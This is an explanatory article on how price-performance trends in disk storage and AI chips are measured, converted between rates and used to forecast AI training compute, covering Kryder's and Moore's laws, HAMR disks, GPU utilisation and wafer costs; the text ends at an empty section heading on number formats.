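# Price-Performance Trends in Storage and Processors, and Their Use in Forecasting AI Compute

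## What the curves measure and how a rate is read from them

Price-performance is the amount of computing speed or storage capacity that one dollar buys. *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus, 2002) estimates that computer performance per dollar, after inflation, had improved by a factor of one to five trillion since 1900, or 30 to 35% a year for a century. Most of that improvement came after the Second World War. Similarly, the cost of a gigabyte on disk fell almost steadily for about thirty years, until floods in Thailand interrupted the decline in 2011. Neither curve has kept a constant pace, and much of the disagreement about them comes from people using the same name for different measurements.

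AI forecasters want these rates because training and running AI systems takes very large numbers of arithmetic operations, which developers perform on hardware they buy or rent. The number they can perform depends on their budget and on how many operations a dollar buys. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, counts improving hardware price-performance among the central causes of the growth in training runs. If the largest budgets triple and price-performance grows tenfold, the largest affordable training run grows thirtyfold. When that happens depends on how fast price-performance improves, and past estimates of the time it takes to grow tenfold range from under four years to about sixteen.

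### The hardware and its units

A disk drive stores data as magnetised spots on spinning platters. Engineers track its progress by areal density, the number of bits per square inch of disk surface. Buyers care about cost per byte, the drive's price divided by its capacity. A 10-terabyte drive at $200 would cost $20 per terabyte.

The other storage and memory products are chips, and CSIS, a Washington think tank, distinguishes three kinds in *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*. NAND flash, used in solid-state drives, keeps its contents when the power is off. DRAM is the short-term working memory of laptops, phones and servers. HBM (high-bandwidth memory) is a connected stack of DRAM chips that sits beside an AI chip and feeds it data quickly. DRAM prices fell for decades but have recently been rising.

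A processor takes in data, computes with it and outputs the result. An accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI, which is mostly the multiplication of large grids of numbers. The main examples are Nvidia's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units, first used for computer games) and Google's TPUs.

The usual measure of a processor's speed is FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second. Each operation is one addition or multiplication of numbers that may have a fractional part. The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, the total number of these operations it performs. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU from 2022, has a listed speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI takes $26,000 as its typical price in 2025, which gives about 38 billion FLOP/s per dollar.

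A figure for FLOP/s per dollar is also hard to interpret without knowing the number format, such as 16-bit. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) explains that numbers with fewer bits are less precise but quicker to process, and that halving the bits usually doubles the speed. The chart in Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32-bit numbers throughout for consistency, although AI training now mostly uses shorter ones. Epoch AI's more recent series multiplies each chip's speed by the number of bits, so that using shorter numbers does not by itself raise a chip's measured performance.

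### Components per chip and computation per dollar

Moore's law began as a statement about the number of components on a chip, though people often quote it as a rate of price-performance improvement. *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Gordon Moore, 1965) explains that adding components to a chip lowers the cost of each one, because they share the same silicon and packaging, until defects ruin so many chips that the cost per component rises again. In 1965, the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per chip. Moore observed that this number had been doubling every year and projected that it would reach 65,000 by 1975.

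The article also implies a second rate, for cost. Moore expected the cheapest chip of 1970 to hold about 1,000 components and the manufacturing cost per component to be a tenth of its 1965 level. The component count would therefore grow twentyfold in five years, or 82% a year, while the number of components made per dollar would grow only tenfold, or 58% a year.

Ten years later Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, slowed the projection to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade, because he thought designers were running out of clever ways to pack a circuit. He had also switched from counting components on the cheapest chips to counting them on the most complex ones. Tuomi, in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, traces how the law was restated after that. In the 1980s people said that transistors doubled every 18 months. By the early 1990s they said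 this of microprocessor power, and later in that decade of computing power at a fixed cost. Tuomi thinks none of the common versions ever fitted the data, which is a harsh judgment, but the changes in wording are hard to dispute. Intel's *Press Kit* now defines the law as a doubling of transistors every two years "with minimal rise in cost", which makes cost part of the definition again.

Computation per dollar follows the component count only if the price of a chip stays constant and each component contributes as much speed as before, and neither is guaranteed. According to Stanford University's *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026), the cost per transistor tracked the prediction fairly well from 2004 until about 2012, then levelled off. People have likewise extended Kryder's law, a 2005 claim about areal density, to cost per byte.

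### Straight lines on a logarithmic scale

A quantity grows exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor every year. On an ordinary chart, it seems to lie flat for years and then shoot up. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. Exponential growth therefore appears as a straight line, which is steeper when growth is faster.

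Analysts estimate a growth rate by taking the logarithm of each value and fitting a straight line to the results over time. Del Sozzo and colleagues write the model as Y = αe^(βt), where Y is the quantity, t the year and α the starting level. Taking logarithms gives ln Y = ln α + βt, and an ordinary linear regression can estimate the slope β. The yearly growth is then e^β − 1 and the doubling time is ln 2/β. A slope of 0.40 means growth of 49% a year, not 40%, because growth compounds within the year.

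Epoch AI's series for AI chips shows how uneven data affect such a fit. For each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, Epoch AI divides the combined speed of the chips sold by the dollars spent on them. The result rose from 5.6 × 10¹¹ to 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second per dollar. A line through only the first and last quarters would rise by about 40% a year, while the regression through all twelve gives 49%, with a 90% confidence interval of 36 to 66%. The two rates differ because growth was uneven. Price-performance rose 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The 49% figure is therefore a fair average for the three years, but growth was close to that rate in hardly any shorter period within them.

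A regression returns a rate for any set of points, even if they don't lie on a straight line. In *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* (2014), Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber made this complaint about popular books that call every information technology exponential. Their chart of DRAM capacity per dollar was almost perfectly straight for many years and then bent towards slower growth. A single line fitted to the whole chart would be too shallow for the early years and too steep for the late ones. The fitted rate therefore depends heavily on the time window, meaning the first and last years chosen.

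### Converting between rates

Authors state the same rate in different forms. If g is the yearly growth, written as a fraction (0.49 for 49%), then

- doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)
- tenfold time = ln 10 / ln(1 + g), which is about 3.32 doubling times

To convert a doubling time or tenfold time in years back to an annual growth rate, use g = 2^(1/doubling time) − 1 or g = 10^(1/tenfold time) − 1. Some papers instead give orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year, which is one divided by the tenfold time. Epoch AI's study of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 found a doubling time of 2.46 years, which is equivalent to a tenfold time of 8.17 years, 0.122 orders of magnitude a year, or growth of about 33% a year.

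Estimates of growth in computing power per dollar vary widely. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) put it at about tenfold every four years over the previous quarter of a century. The fourth root of 10 is 1.78, so that is 78% a year. For the most recent years in its data, the same page gives a much slower rate of tenfold every 10 to 16 years. At 12 years, for example, growth is 21% a year, since the twelfth root of 10 is 1.21. Epoch AI's more recent estimate, for 2023 to 2025, lies between these rates at 49% a year, which gives a doubling time of ln 2/ln 1.49, or 1.7 years.

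| Rate as stated | Yearly growth | Doubling time | Tenfold time | Growth over ten years | Yearly fall in the cost of a fixed amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold in 4 years | 78% | 1.2 years | 4 years | 316-fold | 44% |
| Tenfold in 12 years | 21% | 3.6 years | 12 years | 7-fold | 17% |
| 49% a year | 49% | 1.7 years | 5.8 years | 54-fold | 33% |

The last column is there because writers on storage tend to quote falling cost per byte, while writers on processors quote rising speed per dollar. If a dollar buys 49% more, the old amount costs 1/1.49 of its former price, a fall of 33%. A 33% yearly fall in disk prices is therefore the same rate of improvement as 49% yearly growth in processor speed per dollar.

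A popular shortcut is to divide 70 by the percentage growth rate to get the doubling time. It works well for interest rates but underestimates the doubling time when growth is fast. At 49% a year, it gives 1.4 years instead of 1.7.

### Real and nominal prices

Nominal prices are what buyers paid at the time. Real prices are those same prices converted to the dollars of a single year, usually with the consumer price index, which tracks the cost of what households buy. A dollar bought more in 2023 than in 2025, so converting a 2023 price to 2025 dollars raises it. This makes older hardware look more expensive and growth in price-performance look faster.

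The H100 makes a clean example, because the chip stayed the same. Epoch AI has its price going from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025, which is 15% more speed per nominal dollar. In constant dollars the gain from early 2023 to late 2025 is about 25%. For the series as a whole, growth is 45% a year in nominal dollars and 49% in real ones. The two are linked by

1 + real growth = (1 + nominal growth) × (1 + inflation)

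and 1.49/1.45 implies inflation of a little under 3% a year.

At these rates, the inflation adjustment is small compared with the width of the confidence interval, but it matters more for slow curves. With inflation at 3%, a product whose price-performance grows 10% a year in nominal dollars doubles in 7.3 years, against 5.6 years in real dollars. Del Sozzo and colleagues report nominal prices and leave the choice of price index to the reader, so their price trends need adjusting before they can be compared with Our World in Data's, which are in 2024 dollars. Both sources use purchase prices, which, as Our World in Data points out, exclude the costs of electricity, cooling and buildings.

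### Peak and delivered performance

Nearly all of these curves use peak performance, the speed on the specification sheet. The maker calculates it by multiplying the number of operations the chip can perform per clock cycle by its maximum clock rate. Real work runs slower because the chip waits for data from memory or other chips, and lowers its clock rate when it draws too much power or gets too hot. The usual measure of this shortfall is model FLOP utilisation, the number of operations the AI model itself requires divided by the number the hardware could have performed at peak in the same time.

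Even experts often get a low share of peak performance from their chips. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, report that training on a group of Nvidia's own clusters averaged about 20% of peak over two weeks, when 35 to 50% is considered healthy. Only about a fifth of the workloads reported this measure, so the true average could be quite different. Reported figures can also be wrong. One job on 288 GPUs was reported at 54%, but counters on the chips showed 26%, because the software had miscounted the operations in an unusual model design.

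Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a training run on 6,144 Nvidia GB300 GPUs, each with a peak of 2,250 trillion FLOP/s. The run reached 21% of peak when it was going smoothly, and averaged 18% when the slow minutes after each restart are included. Only 77% of the 21.9-day period went into steps that survived into the final model. The rest was lost to crashes, reloading and other uses of the cluster. Over the whole period, the run therefore achieved roughly 14% (18% × 77%) of the computation implied by the GPUs' specified peak.

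Measured speed can also slightly exceed the advertised peak. *LLMQ*, a 2025 paper on training with cheaper GPUs, includes a test of one large matrix multiplication, which is about the easiest work for such a chip. An L40S data-centre card reached three quarters of its advertised speed, while two consumer cards reached 103% and 108% of theirs.

Estimating a training budget from hardware requires a figure for utilisation. Epoch AI divides a training run's FLOP by the chip's peak speed times utilisation to get the GPU time needed, then multiplies by the rental price. It assumes utilisation between 0.15 and 0.35. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP on chips with the H100's peak speed would take 0.8 million GPU-hours at 0.35 and 1.9 million at 0.15, so the estimated cost more than doubles across that range for the same hardware and rental price.

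Del Sozzo and colleagues still prefer peak figures for measuring trends, reasonably, because specification sheets exist for every GPU since 2007 and no single benchmark covers them all. If utilisation stays constant, delivered price-performance grows at the same rate as peak price-performance, so its line on the chart is lower but parallel. If utilisation changes over time, the two rates differ. For example, if peak price-performance had grown 49% a year for five years while utilisation fell from 40% to 20%, delivered price-performance would have grown by only about 30% a year.

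## How denser disks became cheaper storage

Disk storage became cheaper mostly because each drive came to hold more, while the price of a drive hardly moved. In *Moore's Law Scaling Realities for Storage Components*, Fontana, Decad and Biskeborn (2017) collected nine years of industry figures at IBM. By those figures, the average drive sold for $63 in both 2008 and 2016, but its capacity rose from about 230 GB to about 1,630 GB. The extra capacity came from more bits on each square inch of platter and more platter surface in the average drive. Extra surface adds to the cost of every drive, whereas extra density can add almost nothing once the maker has developed it, though developing it has become slow and expensive.

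### Writing and reading a bit

A platter carries a thin film of tiny magnetic grains, each of which can point in one of two directions. A head at the end of an arm flies just above the spinning surface. A coil in the head writes a bit by producing a magnetic field that turns a small patch of grains one way or the other, and a sensor in the same head reads the bit by detecting the field the grains give off. The patches lie along circular tracks, so areal density is tracks per inch multiplied by bits per inch along a track. Fontana and colleagues explain that the width of the write head normally sets the width of a bit, while the bit's length depends on how fast the head switches and how fast the platter moves beneath it.

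Frey and Sun's *Magnetic nanoparticle information storage applications* puts the density of IBM's first disk drive, in 1956, at 2,000 bits per square inch. Trantham's *Mass Capacity Storage in an AI Era* (2026) gives bit dimensions for two much later densities. At 10 billion bits per square inch, a bit is 803 nanometres wide and 80 long. At a trillion, it is 51 wide and 13 long, and the sensor that reads it has shrunk from 520 nanometres across to 33. Most of this hundredfold gain in density came from narrower tracks.

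### What raised density

Smaller bits produce weaker magnetic fields, so much of the progress in the 1990s came from better sensors. Older heads read data with the same kind of coil they used to write it. Early in the decade, IBM introduced heads containing a strip of metal whose electrical resistance changes in a magnetic field, and in 1997 it introduced a far more sensitive version based on an effect called giant magnetoresistance. Density grew by as much as 100% a year during the decade, according to Frey and Sun.

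In August 2005, Scientific American's *Kryder's Law* profiled Mark Kryder, then chief technology officer of the drive maker Seagate, and its headline gave the trend in disk density its name. The article contrasts the doubling of processor speed every 18 months with the faster growth of disk density, which had risen 50-million-fold since 1956, but it never states the law as a formula. It also describes Kryder's worry that bits were becoming too small to stay stable in the drives of the time, which magnetised them flat along the surface. Seagate's answer was perpendicular recording, in which the magnetisation points into or out of the platter. This allows a stronger writing field, and therefore a film that can hold smaller bits.

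Drives of this kind went on sale from about 2005, and for a while they improved as Kryder had hoped. He expected them to reach 400 or 500 billion bits per square inch within four years, and Fontana and colleagues report 530 billion for disks in 2009. He also expected a trillion in about six years, with the help of more exotic methods. Disks reached that density in 2015, roughly four years late.

Manufacturers then increased the capacity of perpendicular recording drives by using shingled tracks. A write head has to be fairly wide to produce a strong field, but a read sensor can be narrower. A shingled drive therefore writes each track partly over the previous one, like roof tiles, and reads the strip left exposed. However, rewriting one track destroys data on the next. Rosenthal, Rosenthal and colleagues (2012), in *The Economics of Long-Term Digital Storage*, counted the method among the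 industry's "desperate measures", because a shingled drive can in effect only append data, and either the drive or the operating system has to work around that. The capacity gain is also modest, at around 10 to 20% according to StorageNewsletter (2026).

Helium-filled drives, which went on sale in 2013, increased capacity mainly by adding recording surface. Helium is about a seventh as dense as air, so platters spin in it with less drag and flutter, and makers can use thinner platters and stack them closer together. The first helium drive had seven platters, while its maker's air-filled drives had five. Steadier platters also help the head follow narrower tracks.

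### Why small grains forget

Shingling and helium bought time, but neither removed the limit that Kryder's engineers had run into. Heat makes the magnetisation of every grain jitter, and now and then a jitter is large enough to flip it. The standard formula for the average time before that happens is

τ = τ₀ e^(KV/kT)

V is the grain's volume, K measures how firmly its material holds a direction, T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature to energy. The constant τ₀ is around a billionth of a second. If KV/kT is 40, a grain keeps its direction for about seven years on average. If the volume halves, the ratio drops to 20 and the average falls to about half a second. Because the relationship is exponential, grains go from reliable to useless over a small range of sizes. Physicists call this the superparamagnetic limit.

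Denser recording needs smaller grains, because the edge of a bit follows the outlines of its grains, and a bit made of a few large grains has a ragged edge that gives a noisy signal. Smaller grains stay stable against heat only in a material with a higher magnetic anisotropy (K). But a higher K also makes the grains harder to write, and a write head of a given size can produce only a limited field. Past a certain density, no material is both stable enough to keep data and writable at room temperature.

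Heat-assisted magnetic recording, or HAMR, avoids this problem by making the film briefly easier to write. TechSpot's *Seagate is now shipping HAMR disk drives holding up to 44TB* describes a laser diode built into the head, which heats a tiny spot for less than a nanosecond. The surface reaches more than 400 °C, according to heise online's *Seagate Mozaic 4+*, and at that temperature a much weaker field can turn the grains. When the spot cools, K returns to its normal high value and the bit remains stable.

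Seagate was already researching HAMR in 2005, and Rosenthal and colleagues note that earlier industry roadmaps showed it replacing ordinary perpendicular recording by early 2010. It proved far harder and more expensive than the industry had predicted. Trantham said in March 2026 that Seagate had been shipping it in volume for more than 15 months, which suggests that volume shipments began only around the end of 2024. *Diminishing Returns* (Rosenthal, 2013) explains how the expense slows density growth. If each new generation of disks costs more to develop while sales stay level, it must stay on the market longer to earn the money back. For example, if every generation adds 30% to density, releasing one each year raises density 30% a year, but releasing one every two years raises it only 14% a year.

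Rosenthal and colleagues expected the superparamagnetic limit to hold densities well under 100 trillion bits per square inch, still far above anything on sale. Trantham lists several practical obstacles that drives will meet sooner: very small grains lose some of their magnetic strength and no longer all become writable at the same temperature, tiny sensors have thermal noise of their own, and the head must fly even closer to a surface that has to be smoother.

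### From density to dollars

The capacity of a drive is its areal density times the area that holds data. The cost per byte follows directly:

cost per byte = drive cost / (areal density × usable area per surface × number of surfaces)

with density counted in bytes. For a buyer the drive cost is the price; for a maker it is the cost of production.

The largest drive that Seagate (2026) sells in volume holds 44 TB. It has ten platters, according to Tom's Hardware's *Seagate begins shipping 44TB hard drives with HAMR tech to data centers*, so each of its twenty surfaces holds 2.2 TB. Seagate now quotes density in terabytes per disk, which is the areal density multiplied by the usable area of both sides. This drive stores 4.4 TB per disk. If about seven square inches of each surface hold customer data, its areal density is about 2.5 trillion bits per square inch.

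The price is harder to pin down, because cloud companies buy these drives under private contracts. An average can stand in for it. In July to September 2026 Seagate took $3.4 billion from data-centre customers, according to ServerNews' *Квартальная выручка Seagate в ЦОД-сегменте подскочила на 63 %* (2026). In the same quarter it shipped them 198 exabytes (198 million TB) of "nearline" capacity, the trade's name for large data-centre disks, as 鲍's *希捷电话会* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's earnings call, records. That makes about $17 per terabyte, or roughly $750 for a 44 TB drive if it sells at the average:

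$750 / (2.2 TB × 20 surfaces) ≈ $17 per TB

The calculation returns the average cost per terabyte that went into it, so it doesn't show what anyone pays for this particular model, but it can show the effect of changing one factor at a time. If Seagate reached 5 TB per disk and charged the same for the drive, capacity would be 50 TB and the cost would fall 12%, to $15 per terabyte. The drive's price can also change. Figures in *Seagate HAMRing customers* (Mellor, 2026) give an average of about $15 per terabyte for April to June, so the average rose about 15% in one quarter even though the drives became no less dense.

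### Why another platter helps less

Adding platters raises capacity too, but each comes with its own pair of heads. Write the cost of making a drive as F + nP, where F covers the motor, case and electronics, n is the number of platters and P is the cost of one platter with its heads. Each platter has two surfaces, so the cost per byte is proportional to

(F/n + P) / (2 × density × area)

Adding platters spreads F over more bytes but doesn't change P. Suppose F is half the cost of a ten-platter drive and the platters are the other half. An eleventh platter then adds 10% to the capacity and 5% to the cost, so each byte becomes 4.5% cheaper. A 10% rise in density at no extra cost makes each byte 9% cheaper. Doubling the density would halve the cost per byte, while doubling the number of platters would cut it by only a quarter, and no number of platters could cut it by more than half.

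The fixed height of the standard 3.5-inch drive also limits how many platters it can hold. Rosenthal and colleagues warned in 2012 that makers could add very few more without making the drive taller. Yet Fontana and colleagues show that makers went from four platters to seven or eight between 4 TB and 10 TB drives, while capacity per platter rose from 1 TB to about 1.3 or 1.4 TB. The 2.5-fold increase in capacity therefore came from nearly doubling the number of platters and raising density by about a third.

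Seagate has since chosen to stay at ten platters per drive, which its management says avoids added cost and mechanical complexity. Western Digital plans to use eleven in its second generation of HAMR drives, according to 鲍's *西部数据电话会* (2026), a report on the company's October call.

Denser drives also use less electricity per byte stored, a saving that the purchase price per byte does not include. El Batal and Prohofsky (2025), in *AI Driven Mass Storage Evolution*, compare 24 TB and 40 TB drives with ten platters each. Storing an exabyte takes 42,000 of the 24 TB model or 25,000 of the 40 TB model, and electricity use falls from about 3.3 to 2.0 million kilowatt-hours a year. These are a manufacturer's figures for its own product, but the saving comes almost entirely from using fewer drives.

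### How much of the fall came from density

Rosenthal and colleagues give Kryder's law as a doubling of density roughly every two years. People still apply the law to cost as well. For example, Rosenthal (2025), in *The Bathtub Curve*, defines the "Kryder rate" as the rate at which technology improves cost per byte. Kryder encouraged this by assuming in his projections that cost per gigabyte was roughly inversely proportional to density, which is equivalent to holding the drive cost and the total surface constant in the identity above.

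David Rosenthal, who studied digital preservation at Stanford's libraries, had made the same assumption, and readers objected. His co-author Daniel Rosenthal then compared density with price over about two decades. *BIts per square inch vs. Dollars per GB* (Rosenthal, 2012) reports that, in this comparison, density accounted for about three quarters of the fall in cost per gigabyte. The post doesn't show the calculation, but the figure is most naturally read as a share of the logarithm of the fall, because the logarithms of separate factors add up. On that reading, if the cost had fallen 100-fold, density would account for a factor of about 32 and everything else for a factor of about 3.

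So over those decades Kryder's assumption was a little pessimistic, because prices fell faster than density rose. Rosenthal suggested three causes for the other quarter and thought that each had gone into reverse by 2012:

- Economies of scale: makers had sold more drives nearly every year, which spread their fixed costs, but sales were now declining.
- Manufacturing technology: drives had become cheaper to build, but HAMR was proving extraordinarily hard to make.
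- Profit margins: competition had driven them down to low single digits, but mergers and the 2011 floods in Thailand had pushed them up again.

Rosenthal concluded that cost would fall no faster than density in the medium term, and might fall more slowly. But IBM's figures show that cost fell faster from 2012 to 2016. Density rose from 750 to 1,100 billion bits per square inch, a factor of 1.5, while the price per gigabyte fell from 10 cents to 3.9 cents, a factor of 2.6. Part of that fall was prices recovering after the floods. But the average drive also held two and a half times as much in 2016 as in 2012, for nearly the same price ($63 against $65). On a logarithmic scale, density explains less than half of that gain in capacity, and more surface per drive explains the rest. Rosenthal's three causes do not include this increase in surface. Makers were adding platters, and buyers were moving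 from small laptop disks to large data-centre ones, so the average drive could change without any change in technology.

Rosenthal was right about the individual causes, though. Fontana and colleagues report that drive sales peaked at 652 million in 2010 and fell to 425 million by 2016. Margins are also high again. Mellor reports that Seagate's net income was 36% of its revenue in April to June 2026.

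### Disk, flash and tape compared

Fontana and colleagues asked the same question of three storage media. They start from the case where a square inch of medium always costs the same to make. If density then grows by a fraction α each year, cost per bit falls by

β = α / (1 + α)

If storage followed Moore's law, its density would double every two years, growing 41% a year, and its cost would fall 29% a year. None of the three media reached either rate. The table compares their actual price declines with those that density growth alone would have produced.

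| Medium and period | Yearly growth in density | Yearly fall in cost expected from density | Actual yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disk, 2008–2016 | 14% | 12% | 21% |
| Disk, 2013–2016 | 7% | 7% | 18% |
| NAND flash, 2008–2016 | 33% | 25% | 25% |
| NAND flash, 2013–2016 | 33% | 25% | 20% |
| LTO tape, 2008–2016 | 21% | 17% | 19% |
| LTO tape, 2013–2016 | 25% | 20% | 10% |

The tape figures in the last row are the least reliable, because the source of the prices changed partway through. Flash prices followed the formula for eight years and then fell more slowly than it predicts, which suggests that each square inch was becoming more expensive. Fontana and colleagues draw that conclusion for storage in general, but it doesn't fit their disk figures, where prices fell much faster than density rose in both periods. They attribute this to competition, or to density gains too small to raise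 costs. The growing recording surface of the average drive is a simpler explanation for most of the difference, so disk prices are poor evidence about progress in recording.

The three media also faced different limits. A disk bit in 2017 measured 58 by 11 nanometres, with little room to shrink. A bit on LTO tape, the cartridge format many archives use, measured about 3,200 by 47 nanometres, so tape engineers could shrink it with methods already developed for disks. They had reached 207 billion bits per square inch in the laboratory, compared with 4 billion in products. Flash makers had stopped shrinking their cells and were stacking them instead, about 40 layers deep. Stacking lowers the cost per bit as long as the factory can process all the layers in one round. Fontana and colleagues expected taller stacks to need two or more rounds, so they expected density to rise faster than cost fell.

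Flash has since overtaken disks in capacity, and StorageNewsletter gives 122 TB for the largest solid-state drives. Flash is still more expensive, though. In the IBM figures, it cost about eight times as much per gigabyte as disk in 2016. In October 2026, when memory chips were scarce, the Chinese financial outlet 中新经纬 cited a ratio of about 20 in *存储硬盘三巨头之一，宣布大举扩产* (2026).

### Disks in late 2026

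The densest disks in volume production hold 4.4 TB per platter, compared with about 1.4 TB for the 10 TB drives of 2017. That is a growth rate of about 14% a year, the same as Fontana and colleagues found for 2008 to 2016 and far below the rates of the 1990s. Seagate has demonstrated 8 TB per platter in the laboratory. The company's next product, with more than 50 TB in ten platters, should reach customers for testing by the end of 2027.

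HAMR is now a mainstream product, but so far only from Seagate. The company expects it to account for about half of its nearline capacity shipments by the end of 2026, with the 44 TB generation making up about half of that. Western Digital still ships drives of up to 40 TB without heated heads. It expects two large cloud customers to finish testing its first HAMR drives in early 2027 and plans volume shipments in the first half of that year. Toshiba is further behind and has yet to release its drives in the 30 TB class, Shilov (2026) reports in *Toshiba to double HDD production capacity as 30TB-class loom*.

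Denser recording also lowers production costs less than it used to. On Seagate's October call, an analyst said the company's cost per terabyte was falling by a mid-single-digit percentage, compared with 15% in the past. The finance chief replied that higher prices for purchased components were cancelling out savings on the parts Seagate makes itself.

Seagate, Western Digital and Toshiba are the only large makers of disk drives left. Seagate and Western Digital both say they will meet demand by raising density while keeping the number of drives they can make roughly constant. Toshiba, whose share is a little over 10% by capacity, is expanding production instead. Evertiq's *Toshiba to double HDD capacity for AI data centres* (2026) reports that the company will spend about $380 million on its plant in the Philippines to double its 2025 output of data-centre disks within fiscal 2027. Making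 more drives of the same density will add to the supply of storage, but it can lower the production cost per byte only through economies of scale.

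## Why a dollar buys more computation

Disks became cheaper per byte while the price of a drive hardly moved. AI chips have become far more expensive, and a dollar buys more computation only because their speed has risen faster than their price. Price-performance is the product of three factors:

FLOP/s per dollar = (transistors / production cost) × (FLOP/s / transistors) × (production cost / price)

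Transistors are the electrical switches that make up a chip. The first factor depends on manufacturing, the second on design, and the third on the seller's gross margin, which is the share of the price left after production costs.

Nvidia's B200, a data-centre GPU from 2024, makes a convenient example. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA's B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* puts the gross margin on the chip at about 80%, which implies a price of roughly $32,000. The B200 has 208 billion transistors and a peak speed of about 2,250 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. A dollar of production cost therefore pays for about 32.5 million transistors, each transistor contributes about 10,800 FLOP/s, and 20 cents of the buyer's dollar goes into production:

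32.5 million × 10,800 × 0.20 ≈ 70 billion FLOP/s per dollar

The older H100 offers about 38 billion at its 2025 price.

### Smaller transistors on dearer wafers

Manufacturers print many copies of a chip on a silicon wafer and then cut the wafer up. The cost of a transistor is the cost of the wafer divided by the number of transistors on its working chips. Smaller features put more transistors on each wafer, but printing them takes more steps and more expensive machines, so the wafer costs more too. *ChipletPart* (2025), a paper on splitting designs into smaller chips, uses published estimates in which logic circuits shrink about tenfold between the 45-nanometre and 10-nanometre manufacturing generations, while a wafer becomes 2.6 times as expensive. If the same share of chips works, each transistor costs about 3.8 times less.

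More recent generations have brought much smaller savings. Patel and Ahmad (2022), in *TSMC's 3nm Conundrum, Does It Even Make Sense?*, examined the move from 5 to 3 nanometres at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's GPUs. In the best case, logic became 56% denser and wafers 35% more expensive, so a dollar bought about 15% more transistors. They call this the weakest improvement from a major generation in more than 50 years. For a typical chip, a dollar bought no more transistors than before, because about 30% of the chip is on-chip memory (SRAM), and SRAM cells stayed the same size in the main 3-nanometre version. According to *The Future of Memory* (2025), SRAM cells stopped shrinking because each one holds its bit through a balance between matched transistors, and manufacturers can't match them closely enough near atomic scale. Logic circuits avoid the problem because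 each stage restores the signal.

The 2-nanometre generation raises transistor density by only about 15%. Early rumours put its wafers at $30,000. Jones (2025), in *IEDM 2025*, pointed out that this would be more than 1.5 times the price of a 3-nanometre wafer, and expected TSMC to charge less. PhoneArena later reported a price of $22,000 to $24,000, an increase of 10 to 20%, which would leave the cost per transistor about flat. That increase is relative to a 3-nanometre wafer price of $20,000. If the price is $18,000, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's wafer pricing now $18,000 for a 3nm wafer*, the increase is 22 to 33% and each transistor costs 6 to 16% more.

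Analysts disagree about when transistors stopped getting cheaper. Or-Bach, who runs a company developing three-dimensional chips, cites a 2023 talk in which Google's Milind Shah said that the cost per transistor had been flat since the 28-nanometre generation. Or-Bach had predicted this in 2014 and has a commercial interest in the claim. The claim is also hard to reconcile with Patel and Ahmad's statement that a 15% gain was the weakest in 50 years, since it implies that several earlier generations brought no gain at all.

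Sources disagree less about current transistor costs. In *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, Bajarin (2026) estimates that a billion transistors on a large AI chip cost about $5.40 to make at 5 nanometres and will cost about $11 at A16, TSMC's generation after 2 nanometres. His model is proprietary, and he is more confident about the direction than the exact figures. Large chips also cost more per transistor than small ones, because a single defect can ruin more silicon. The evidence suggests that the cost per transistor for AI chips is flat or rising.

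This has only a small effect on the price of an AI chip. Epoch AI assumes that the wafer used for the B200's logic costs $17,000. Each B200 needs two dies (single pieces of silicon) of about 800 square millimetres, and a wafer has room for about 65 of them. If 60% of the dies work, each good one costs about $440 and the pair about $870, which is around 14% of the chip's production cost and less than 3% of its price. If the logic became twice as expensive and Nvidia kept the same dollar profit per chip, the price would therefore rise by less than 3%. The B200's high-bandwidth memory costs more than its logic, about $2,900, and the packaging that joins the two costs about $1,100.

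### Why clocks stopped getting faster

Until about 2004, smaller transistors also made processors faster by allowing higher clock rates. The IBM scientist Robert Dennard and his co-authors described the reason in 1974. The power a transistor uses in switching is roughly proportional to CV²f, where C is its capacitance (the charge it needs per volt), V the voltage and f the clock rate. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension to 0.7 of its former size. Capacitance and voltage can then also fall to 0.7, and the clock can run 1/0.7 times as fast. Power per transistor becomes

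0.7 × 0.7² × (1/0.7) = 0.49

The power a transistor uses and its area both fall to 0.49 times their previous values, so each square millimetre of the chip gives off as much heat as before, even though the clock runs 43% faster.

This worked only while the voltage could keep falling. At very low voltages, transistors leak current even when switched off, so designers had to stop lowering the voltage. At a constant voltage, the same shrink and rise in clock rate halve each transistor's area but leave its power unchanged. Heat per square millimetre therefore doubles, and cooling becomes impractical after a generation or two.

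### Parallel and specialised circuits

Chip designers turned to fitting more operations into each clock cycle. A GPU has thousands of simple arithmetic units that apply the same instruction to different data. This suits AI well because AI relies on multiplying matrices (grids of numbers), and each entry in the product can be calculated independently.

In 2017 Nvidia added Tensor Cores, circuits that multiply small grids of numbers directly. The first version performed 64 multiply-and-add steps per clock cycle, while an ordinary core performed one (Del Sozzo et al.). They also use energy more efficiently. In *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024), Nvidia's chief scientist reports that on an older manufacturing process, fetching an instruction and its data takes about 30 picojoules, while one 16-bit multiply-and-add takes 1.5. A Tensor Core instruction has the same overhead but uses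 110 picojoules for arithmetic. Because heat limits how much energy a chip can use, energy saved on overhead is available for more computation.

Specialisation also means leaving out what AI doesn't need, such as circuits for the 64-bit numbers often used in scientific simulations. Nvidia has cut these circuits so far that its B300 GPU of 2025 is about 63 times slower at 64-bit work than its AMD rival, the MI355X.

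### Number formats with fewer bits

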